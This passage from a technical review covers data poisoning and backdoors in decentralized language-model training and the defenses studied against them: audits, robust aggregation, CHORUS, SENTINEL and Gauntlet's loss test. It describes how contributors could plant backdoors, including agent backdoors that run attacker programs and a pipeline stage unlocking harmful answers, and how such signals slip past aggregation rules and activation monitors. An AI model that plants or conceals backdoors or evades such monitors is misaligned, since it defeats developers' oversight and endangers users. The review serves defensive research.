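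The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the outcome. Clean examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor on their own but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples apparently help the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones.

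The percentage of training text that is poisoned still matters for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models predict clean text when part of their training text is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to each model. This damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls, and an organizer can detect it by testing the model on ordinary text.

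Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, limits the result to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The study also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

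### Whether poison survives later training

This later stage is called post-training. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations and then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. A year before the 250-document result, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison survives both steps (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and tested four attack goals separately.

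| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, affecting up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Survived, and beat a handwritten attack on clean models above 1 billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favor one product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

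The gibberish backdoor also survived at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not clearly at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The later study's 420,000 tokens fall between these amounts, so it is hard to guess whether its backdoor would have survived.

The attack's failure to make models comply with harmful requests is weak evidence of safety. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn the intended behavior. They had trained each model on only about 5% of the full dataset.

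Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior. They pretrained models on poisoned text, then used clean data to train them as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers.

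The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the model, after all post-training, produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

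The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts with the file path and 1.8% with the rare characters. These results come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the documents instead imitated conversations with an agent, the rate for the largest model with the file path was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites an imitated response more easily than it overwrites a "fact" about what a situation requires.

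Their five runs with the smallest dose, 250 documents, come closest to a failed replication of the earlier 250-document result. The backdoor never worked in these runs, which used models of up to 4 billion parameters. But the documents were short. By their figures, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier dose. The behavior was also harder to learn and had to survive post-training.

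Tests with more poisoned documents do not settle whether a constant number is enough for this behavior. With 50,000 documents and the rare characters, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs with the same settings differed widely. For example, the 51.9% in the table is the average of runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

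The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of pretraining tokens to make models prefer one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the shift was about 19 percentage points in both a 65-million-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter one. After post-training, the larger model retained less of the shift, 2.6 points compared with 7.4 in the smaller model.

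The kind of poison may explain the difference. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so many clean training examples can correct it, but few affect the response to a rare trigger. Extrapolating from models with 4 or 13 billion parameters to one the size of Covenant-72B would be speculative.

### Planting and finding poison in a shared dataset

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training dataset. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and simulated the posting so as not to disturb real websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality:

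0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. That seems feasible with automated posting, though protections against bots would lower the rate. Advertisements did not work because their text does not appear in the archived pages.

Covenant-72B was trained mainly on DCLM, a public dataset drawn entirely from Common Crawl. New comments cannot enter the existing dataset, but any poisoned text already in it would reach every contributor, and robust aggregation would not remove it.

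Filters can miss poisoned text that looks normal. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean mathematics training examples. They then tested three programs that look for abnormal text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations of these filters found none of the poison. Rewriting the training text with another model works better against some attacks. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

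*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned pretraining text can teach a model a behavior that appears nowhere in the text, so a filter that looks for the unwanted behavior itself can also fail.

Testing the finished model can also miss the poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports more success with searching for the trigger directly. Ranking candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behavior recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this requires a list of candidates that includes the trigger. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never the real trigger.

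Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs so that researchers can study them. Gaperon-8B, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model, has one, a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces what happens inside the model after the phrase. Simple classifiers trained to recognize the language from the model's internal activity still classified it as English through most of the later layers, so a monitor that looked for signs of French there would miss the backdoor.

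For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, because the harm requires a particular action whatever the trigger was. These checks protect an agent's users, but they do not show the organizer of a training run whether the model contains a backdoor.

### A contributor who trains on other text

A contributor who substitutes its own text does not have to get it past any filter, and nobody else sees it. In Covenant-72B, according to Lidin and colleagues, each contributor took 30 local steps per round, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step. One contributor therefore handled

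30 × 192 × 2,048 = 11,796,480 tokens

in a single round. The 250 documents that sufficed in the experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of that. Spread evenly over the round, they would fill about seven of the 192 sequences in each step, and the contributor could do honest work with the rest.

It could also continue for many rounds. If one of 20 equal contributors always trains on text that is 3.6% poison, poison makes up about 0.18% of all the training text, more than the 0.1% in the main experiments on whether backdoors survive post-training.

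So a single contributor handles more than enough text for the attack, but the attack may still not work. The pretraining experiments trained one model in the ordinary way, and several features of a decentralized run could change the result.

The first is local training. In the ordinary experiments, each poisoned batch directly changed the model under attack. A contributor's 30 steps change only a local copy, and the shared model then receives one combined update. If a backdoor requires a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text, 30 steps on a local copy may contribute much less toward that number than 30 steps on the shared model.

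Compression then removes all but the largest numbers in the contributor's update. The changes that produce a backdoor might be too small to be kept, or they might be unusually large because the poisoned text differs so much from the rest. Unsent changes stay in the contributor's buffer, where they shrink by 5% per round but may still be sent later, so compression could delay a backdoor without preventing it.

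Averaging weakens any poisoned update that gets through. With 20 contributors, only a twentieth of the update reaches the shared model, and a backdoor at a twentieth of its strength may not work at all. An attacker would find it difficult to compensate by sending a larger update in Covenant-72B, because the system scales down oversized updates.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that averaging alone is not a reliable defense. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied participants who each train an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a finished model, and combine it with their neighbors' adapters. When one participant poisoned its adapter, its neighbors' models refused 48–63% of prompts containing the trigger, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. A defense called CHORUS cut this rate to at most 2.2%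 by having each participant compare the behavior of incoming adapters with that of its own and reject suspicious ones before combining any. The experiment shows that a backdoor can spread through combined updates, but an adapter is far smaller than a full model, and the backdoor did not have to persist through a long pretraining run.

Later clean training could also remove the backdoor. Covenant-72B finished pretraining with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and its developers then fine-tuned it on another 14.8 billion. Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that how quickly it did so depended on how they had planted it. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training. A contributor could also wait until late in the run to plant a backdoor, whereas the attackers in those experiments could not control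 when the model trained on their documents.

Covenant-72B also checked whether contributors had used their assigned text. The pretraining experiments had no reason to include such a check. Training a small model with SparseLoCo and one poisoned contributor would test this route much better than any comparison of token counts.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Decentralized groups can also do post-training together, where contributors may exchange text instead of updates. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO is not pretraining, and the attack depends on how GRPO rewards answers.

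Contributors generate several answers to each question and share them. A program gives each answer a reward r, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage, relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of 12 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so correct answers get an advantage of about 1.4 and wrong ones about −0.7. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a malicious contributor inserts an unwanted sentence into a correct solution, training therefore reinforces that sentence along with the mathematics.

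The main experiments used four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them malicious, so 25% of the shared answers came from the attacker. In one attack, the honest models were inserting the phrase "Hail to the Thief" into almost all their solutions within about 40 training iterations. In another, they learned to calculate 2 + 2 as 5, with a success rate of about 90%. A third attack made them import a software library chosen by the attacker in more than half of their programming solutions. The fourth more than doubled the length of their answers.

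Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, which works best when all contributors have the same model, each contributor calculates how likely its own model would be to produce each answer it receives and rejects the improbable ones. In the second, a separate language model reads the answers and filters out suspicious ones. Both defenses are possible because contributors exchange readable text, which is much easier to inspect than pseudo-gradients.

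The defenses stopped every attack except the one that used needlessly long answers. Those answers are correct and contain nothing suspicious, but they make the finished model more expensive to run. Blagoev and colleagues see no practical way to distinguish them from legitimately long ones, other than setting a maximum length for each task.

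## Experiments with manipulated gradients and activations

Contributors to a pretraining run usually exchange long lists of numbers, which can't be filtered for suspicious content the way shared answers can. A contributor can also falsify these numbers directly, without training on poisoned text. To test defenses, researchers have set up training runs in which some machines deliberately send false values. In most of these experiments the attacker tries to stop the model from learning, and only a few test attacks that give the model hidden behavior.

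### Clipping, audits and bans

An early test on language-model pretraining came from Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. Their protocol, BTARD, is for strangers who each hold the whole model and can all download the training text. It combines centered clipping, which limits how far one contributor can shift a single update, with random audits. One training step goes like this:

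1. A public random number assigns each contributor a batch of text. The contributor computes its gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the gradient changes.
2. The contributors cut their gradients into as many parts as there are contributors. Each contributor collects one part from everybody and combines the versions with centered clipping.
3. The contributors jointly generate another random number, which no attacker can predict or control. It picks one or more validators and assigns each of them a contributor to audit. A validator repeats that contributor's computation instead of computing a new gradient of its own.
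4. If the results differ, the validator makes an accusation, and everyone else repeats the computation too. They ban the accused if its gradient was false, and the accuser if it was correct.

A contributor could also cheat in step 2, when it combines the parts. To check for this, the others use the fact that once centered clipping has settled on a result v, the clipped deviations from v cancel out.

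Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ ÷ ‖xᵢ − v‖) = 0

Each contributor publishes a single number, the component of its clipped deviation along a randomly chosen direction, and these numbers must add up to zero. The check therefore uses almost no bandwidth, however large the model is.

Some attackers might refuse to send data. Any contributor can therefore have another one removed, but must leave the run as well. Each use of this rule removes at least one attacker and at most one honest contributor, so a dishonest minority can only shrink. For example, if 7 of 16 contributors are attackers, one use leaves at most 6 attackers among 14 contributors.

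Attackers risk a ban with every false gradient they send, so they can cheat only a limited number of times on average. Gorbunov and colleagues used this limit to prove that attackers delay training but leave no permanent error if fewer than half of the contributors are malicious and everyone draws on the same data.

For the language-model test, Gorbunov and colleagues pretrained ALBERT-large, an older model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines. Seven of the machines were malicious, and each step had one validator. The attackers behaved honestly at first and then all attacked at once, either early or later in training. Some of the attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining from scratch would have taken. Without any attack, the BTARD protocol raised the loss by at most 1.3%. They report that BTARD also remained efficient with 64 machines.

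These attacks were crude, and the language-model test did not include the small-shift attack that Baruch and colleagues designed to evade robust aggregation, because the attackers would have had to exchange extra data at every step. Attackers in a real run might not need that exchange, since Baruch and colleagues' attackers estimated the honest values from their own updates. Gorbunov and colleagues did test the attack on a small image classifier, where it was the only attack for which a single validator was not enough. Two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, guaranteed recovery.

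In principle, the audits could also catch a backdoor, because a validator only needs to detect that a gradient differs from the correct one. A contributor that secretly trained on other text would fail this test, but only if it were audited. With one validator per step, a lone attacker among 16 contributors has a 1 in 16 chance of being audited at each step. If it cheats in 20 steps, it has a 28% chance of never being caught.

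Sabotage must be sustained to be effective, because honest training repairs the damage once the attackers are gone. But a backdoor could remain in the model after its creator is banned, since BTARD does not undo the training steps they already influenced. Gorbunov and colleagues did not test this.

BTARD would also need changes before it could protect a run like Covenant-72B. Contributors in BTARD exchange full gradients at every step, which is far too slow for a large model over home connections. If each round had 30 local steps, an auditor would have to repeat all 30. A lone attacker among 16 contributors would still complete 16 rounds on average before its first audit, but those rounds would contain 480 local steps instead of 16.

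### A hidden signal that gets past RandEigen

Without audits, the organizer depends on the aggregation rule to remove false updates. RandEigen is probably the strongest practical rule for large models. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether a signal designed to look ordinary could get past it.

The experiments were meant to help people who contribute data. Participants in a joint fine-tuning project train on text with a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that they can later show that a model learned from their text. The server is the adversary and uses RandEigen to remove the watermark. The technical problem is the same as with a hostile contributor, because a minority of the updates serve a hidden purpose and RandEigen is supposed to filter them out.

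The RandEigen rule removed ordinary watermarks. In a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, one such watermark left a signal with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹ when the server simply averaged the updates. The p-value is the probability of finding a signal at least this strong in a model that never trained on the marked text. With RandEigen, which filtered out nearly all the marked updates, the p-value rose to 0.385, so there was no evidence of the watermark.

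Huang and colleagues' own method, CAMOMARK, keeps each marked update close to what an honest participant would send, and the signal builds up over many rounds. The table gives the p-values for three models after fine-tuning with RandEigen on question-and-answer text. Values below 0.05 count as detection.

| Participants with marked text | Pythia, 410 million | Qwen, 600 million | Llama, 1 billion |
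|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30, each testing for its own text (3.3% of the data) | 1.69 × 10⁻² | 1.82 × 10⁻² | 3.56 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 of 30, testing together (6.6%) | 7.70 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 of 30, testing together (10%) | 0.104 | 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 of 30, testing together (13.3%) | 2.51 × 10⁻² | 5.11 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.37 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best result in the table, 5.11 × 10⁻¹¹, makes extra marked text look more helpful than it is. The first two rows have the same number of marking participants, yet the Qwen value falls from about 10⁻² to below 10⁻⁶ just because the two participants combine their evidence. For Pythia, more marked text made detection worse. RandEigen's proof applies up to a share of one in twelve. The last two rows exceed that share, but the first two are within it, so the watermark survived under conditions where the guarantee holds.

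This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a small bias in every round, but it shows that a contributor can use that bias to teach a model something that lasts. When two of 30 participants tested together, they could still detect the watermark after further fine-tuning on clean text, after the removal of up to 40% of the parameters, and after training a new model on the old one's answers.

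A backdoor is harder to achieve than a watermark, though. A watermark test adds up tiny preferences over thousands of words, so it can find a signal that no user would notice. A very low p-value is strong evidence that the signal exists, but the signal may still be weak. A backdoor has to change a whole response to a single prompt. Text that teaches a model to misbehave also differs more from honest text than watermarked text does, so the resulting updates may be harder to disguise. Even for the watermark, a simpler disguise that blended marked and clean updates worked in only one of six combinations of model and dataset.

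On the other hand, honest training counteracts a watermark because the watermark affects word choice in ordinary text, but it hardly counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. The experiment therefore makes it plausible, but does not demonstrate, that a backdoor could get past RandEigen. Huang and colleagues also trained only adapters, not whole models.

### Testing what an update makes the model do

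RandEigen and similar rules treat updates as points in space and remove outliers. CHORUS, which Biswas and colleagues designed to defend against backdoors that cause refusals, instead checks the model's answers with each incoming adapter applied.

Two tests check a received adapter for a refusal backdoor, and neither requires anyone to know the trigger. In the first, the receiver puts an example of a refusal into the prompt and counts how often the model copies it. Models with a refusal backdoor copy it much more readily than clean ones. Everyone who has received the same adapter then votes on whether to reject it. The second test looks for a memorized refusal sentence. The receivers collect sentences that the adapter tends to produce and show them to the model in a prompt. Seeing a sentence in the prompt makes a clean model much more likely to produce it, but hardly affects a model that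 has already memorized it.

In the main experiment, with 16 participants and one attacker, each test alone caught about nine in ten of the backdoored adapters, and together they caught all of them. Across all experiments, which used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. Another method, which compares the adapters' numbers, rejected more than a third of the honest ones and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. At least for this kind of backdoor, examining how adapters behave works much better than looking for unusual numbers in them.

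The experiment also shows that a backdoor can take many rounds to become visible. Without a defense, the refusal rate of the worst-affected honest participant stayed near normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds, then climbed to as much as 78%. An organizer who tested the model only halfway through would have missed the backdoor.

CHORUS makes fine-tuning three to four times slower and requires most of each participant's neighbors to be honest. It would also be hard to apply to pretraining. Its tests check specifically for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that inserts a malicious command or a false fact. A half-trained model may not respond to examples in a prompt reliably enough for the tests to work. A validator would also have to run the entire model separately for every contributor's update, which takes a lot of compute with 72 billion parameters.

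### Why averaging defenses fail in a pipeline

All these defenses assume that each contributor holds the whole model. In a pipeline, a contributor holds only some of the layers, and its neighbors depend directly on the numbers it sends. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to examine the security implications.

Robust aggregation compares several estimates of the same quantity. In data parallelism, every contributor estimates the same gradient, so an outlier is suspicious. In a pipeline, a contributor receives activations from one predecessor, and if the run has only one pipeline, there is nothing to compare them with. Adding more pipelines helps only a little, because two contributors with copies of the same layers process different text at any moment. Their activations should therefore differ, and by more than gradients do. Averaging them would also make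 no sense, because the next stage needs the activations for its own batch of text.

Errors also spread from stage to stage. Suppose a model has 16 stages and the contributor at stage 4 sends false activations. All 12 later stages then work with false inputs, so the loss is wrong, and so are the gradients at every stage. A false gradient sent back by stage 4 does less damage because it reaches only stages 1 to 3. In both cases, honest contributors unknowingly pass on the corrupted values and may look guilty themselves.

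Copies of the same layers do average their parameter gradients at the end of a step, and the organizer can use a robust rule there. But cascading errors undermine the rule's main assumption. Suppose a quarter of the contributors at each of the 14 middle stages are malicious, all of them send false activations, and every batch takes a random path through the pipeline. The chance that a batch meets only honest contributors is

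0.75¹⁴ ≈ 0.018

More than 98% of the batches would therefore be corrupted by the end, even though three-quarters of the contributors are honest. An aggregation rule that needs a majority of correct gradients would receive almost none.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the danger by fine-tuning existing models of up to 7 billion parameters, each split across six machines. One stage was malicious and sent either activations with reversed signs or gradients made of random noise. The table shows how perplexity on a collection of web text (lower is better) varied with how often the stage attacked.

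| Model | No attack | False activations, 30% of the time | False activations, 70% | False gradients, 30% | False gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Frequent attacks ruined both models. Rarer attacks had mixed results, and in one case the attacked model was slightly better than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the clean models had trained for too long on too little text, which worsened their results on new text. If so, the "no attack" column is a poor baseline, and small differences from it mean little. An increase from 41 to more than 3,000 is still clear evidence that one stage can ruin a model.

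Under their defense, each contributor holds a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own, and repeats that stage's computation. If the result differs from what the previous stage sent, the contributor raises an alarm. Because a central server relays all messages, the fault must be in either the stage that sent the values or the stage that raised the alarm. The server skips both for that step, and the rest of the pipeline continues.

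Lu and colleagues argue from the design of the defense that it is certain to detect every false message, but they did not test this separately. With the defense, a 7-billion-parameter model under attack reached a perplexity of 53 on the web text, compared with 3,077 without it. The guarantee depends on trusting the server and the first and last stages, and the experiments had only one malicious stage at a time. The extra computing is a serious burden for people who pool their hardware because they lack computing power.

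### SENTINEL's moving averages

Pluralis, the company that builds pipeline systems for decentralized training, wanted a check that does not repeat anyone's work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, estimate that duplicating all the work would halve the speed of training. They instead place verifiers between the stages. Every message passes through a verifier, which compares it with a moving average of earlier messages from the same stage:

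mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · (average of the stage's current activations)

The number β, which is below 1, determines how slowly the moving average changes. The activations for one batch can differ a lot from those for another, but their overall pattern changes slowly during training. A verifier measures the distance between each new message and the moving average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It keeps a separate moving average for the gradients sent back.

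The verifier then has to decide which distances are too large. It looks at recent distances from messages that it accepted, and takes their median and their quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarter). It flags a message if

|distance − median| ≥ k · (upper quartile − lower quartile)

where k starts at 1.5. If the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1 and the median is 1.0, the verifier flags distances of 1.3 or more, as well as those of 0.7 or less. It adjusts k during training so that honest contributors rarely exceed the limit. A contributor that does so several times loses its place in the run, although a long period of good behavior clears earlier violations.

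To deal with cascading errors, a verifier that flags a message warns later verifiers, which then ignore anomalies in the same batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected contributors the moving average of earlier gradients. Training can therefore continue without a restart, and the attacker does not notice any change.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL by pretraining language models from scratch. Most experiments used a 600-million-parameter model, 16 stages and eight contributors per stage, or 128 in all. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged contributors that were really malicious) and recall (the share of malicious contributors that SENTINEL flagged):

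F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows typical results and some of the weakest ones.

| Attack | Model | Contributors | F1 | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 0.6 billion | 128 | 100% | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.6 billion | 128 | 87.8% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Mixture of false activations | 4 billion | 176 | 79.6% | 3.71 | 3.67 |
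| Some weak gradient attacks | 0.6 billion | 128 | 0% | 3.89 to 3.99 | 3.82 |

Without SENTINEL, the zeros raised the loss to 11.8, so the model learned essentially nothing. The defense works against severe sabotage. Dolatabadi and colleagues report an F1 score of more than 90% in their summary of results, but that applies to most of the single attacks and not to the mixtures or the largest model. In the 4-billion-parameter run, SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run where attackers sent outdated activations, more than 60% of the contributors it flagged were honest.

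Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses do little harm. They prove that if the threshold is fixed, undetected attackers can shift the outcome of training only by an amount proportional to it. The experiments mostly support the argument, but what counts as little harm is a matter of judgment. In one case where SENTINEL made no difference, the loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means that perplexity was about 19% higher.

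The SENTINEL experiments also included attackers who knew how the moving average worked and imitated it. SENTINEL caught all of them, because each attacker could observe only its own part of the average. It was less reliable when attackers coordinated. False alarms became much more common when more than about 60% of the malicious contributors attacked at the same time.

All these results depend on four assumptions:

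- **Trusted verifiers.** The organizer has to run the verifiers or otherwise make sure that they are honest. This is realistic, since a verifier needs no graphics card and costs about an eighth as much per hour as a contributor's machine.
- **Honest first and last stages.** The first stage handles the text and the last computes the loss, so the organizer has to supply these machines too.
- **An honest warm-up.** Only honest contributors may take part until the moving averages are reliable. In the experiments this took 1,000 of 5,000 steps, a fifth of the training.
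- **An honest majority at every stage.** Fewer than half of the contributors at each stage may be malicious.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in a permissionless run. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment is enough when each stage has many contributors, but the stages in their experiments were too small for this. Suppose each of the 14 middle stages has eight places, and a quarter of the contributors at these stages are malicious. If the organizer assigns places at random, each stage has about an 11% chance of getting at least four attackers, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one stage does. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the researchers put the same number of attackers at every stage. By the formula in their proof, a run with 16 stages would need about 47 contributors per stage to tolerate a quarter of contributors being malicious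 with 95% certainty.

A contributor could also get past SENTINEL by falsifying its parameter gradients, which it has to combine with those of other contributors who hold copies of the same layers. SENTINEL checks only the messages between stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend robust aggregation for combining the gradients. When they added Krum or Bulyan, SENTINEL still worked against false messages.

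### A backdoor from one middle stage

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a contributor with only middle layers can plant a backdoor, at least during fine-tuning, even though it never sees the text or the model's answers. Dolatabadi and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors out of their study.

One experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, split into four stages and fine-tuned on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and wanted the model to answer harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making malware, whenever the prompt contained a certain word. The attacker could change only its own layers, but it had a copy of the original model and knew which layers it would receive, so it could work out beforehand how to change them.

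After fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger. Fine-tuning without an attack also weakened the model's safety, making about 20% of answers unsafe, so the attack accounts for roughly 74 percentage points. The validation loss, which an organizer would normally watch, was almost the same with and without the attack. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of prompts. A cruder version of the attack caused a visible jump in the loss, and safety training removed its effect.

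Gensyn, where several of the researchers work, published an account of the experiment, *Backdoor in the Middle*, which warns that "learning based verification systems may not provide any security". This seems right for checks that only monitor the loss, but it is less certain for SENTINEL, which examines activations. A stage with changed layers should produce somewhat different activations, but if the change is gradual, SENTINEL's moving average may follow it. Nobody has tested either SENTINEL or Lu and colleagues' duplicate layers against a backdoor. The duplicate layers should do better, because an honestly trained copy of the stage would not contain the attacker's changes.

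Pretraining would be harder to attack in this way. The attacker prepared its changes on a finished model that barely changed during fine-tuning. In pretraining, the parameters start out random and change so much early on that such preparations would soon be useless. The model is more stable late in pretraining, but the attacker would need an up-to-date copy of everyone else's layers, which it might not be able to get in a run like *Agora*, where no party holds the whole model.

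The experiment also had only one contributor per stage. If several contributors hold copies of the same layers and combine their updates, averaging would weaken an attacker's changes, and a robust aggregation rule might filter them out. These obstacles make the 94% a poor estimate for a large pretraining run, though a backdoor could still be possible there. The result does show that holding only a slice of the model doesn't make a contributor harmless.

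### Goals, phases and model sizes

Two experiments pretrained language models, and both tested only sabotage. The experiments on hidden behavior all used fine-tuning. The largest pretrained model, SENTINEL's, had an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's parameters and trained for only 5,000 steps. An organizer can conclude that good defenses exist against contributors who try to sabotage a run. There is no direct evidence that a contributor could leave a backdoor in a large model during pretraining, or that a defense would stop the attack.

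| Experiment | Largest language model | Training phase | Attacker's goal | Defense tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbunov and colleagues | About 18 million parameters | Pretraining | Stop the training | BTARD: clipping, audits and bans |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | Leave a harmless hidden signal | RandEigen |
| Biswas and colleagues | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | Plant a backdoor that causes refusals | CHORUS |
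| Lu and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | Stop the training | Duplicate layers |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | 4 billion | Pretraining | Stop the training | SENTINEL |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 1 billion | Fine-tuning | Plant a backdoor that causes unsafe answers | Only safety training afterwards |

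## Methods for checking contributors' work

Robust aggregation compares contributors' updates with each other. An organizer can also check each update by itself, by measuring its effect on the model, repeating the work behind it, or requiring evidence that the contributor's computer ran the right program. The extra computation ranges from about a tenth of the amount used for training to more than ten thousand times that amount. The checks that add little computation are much better at catching contributors who skip work than those who sabotage the model.

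### Gauntlet's loss test

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet, the system that later selected the updates for Covenant-72B. A validator takes the current model θ and measures how much a contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ improves it:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss on a small sample of text, D, so a positive score means the update helped. β sets the size of the trial step. Lidin and colleagues keep β below the learning rate, because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many and a full step can make a good update look harmful.

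A copied update would pass this test as easily as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own text in every round and compares the update's score on that text with its score on random text:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δ, assigned text) − LossScore(Δ, random text))

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less, and γ, which is below 1, determines how slowly μ changes. An honest contributor's update should help most on the text that produced it, so μ becomes positive over time. A contributor that ignored its assigned text should get +1 in only about half of the comparisons, which keeps μ near 0.

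Here is an example with invented loss values. Contributor A trains honestly, B submits a copy of A's update, and C sends random numbers.

| Contributor | Loss on random text | Loss on own assigned text | LossScore, random | LossScore, assigned | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 2.500 → 2.496 | 2.510 → 2.498 | 0.004 | 0.012 | +1 |
| B (copy of A) | 2.500 → 2.496 | 2.490 → 2.487 | 0.004 | 0.003 | −1 |
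| C (random numbers) | 2.500 → 2.520 | 2.505 → 2.524 | −0.020 | −0.019 | +1 |

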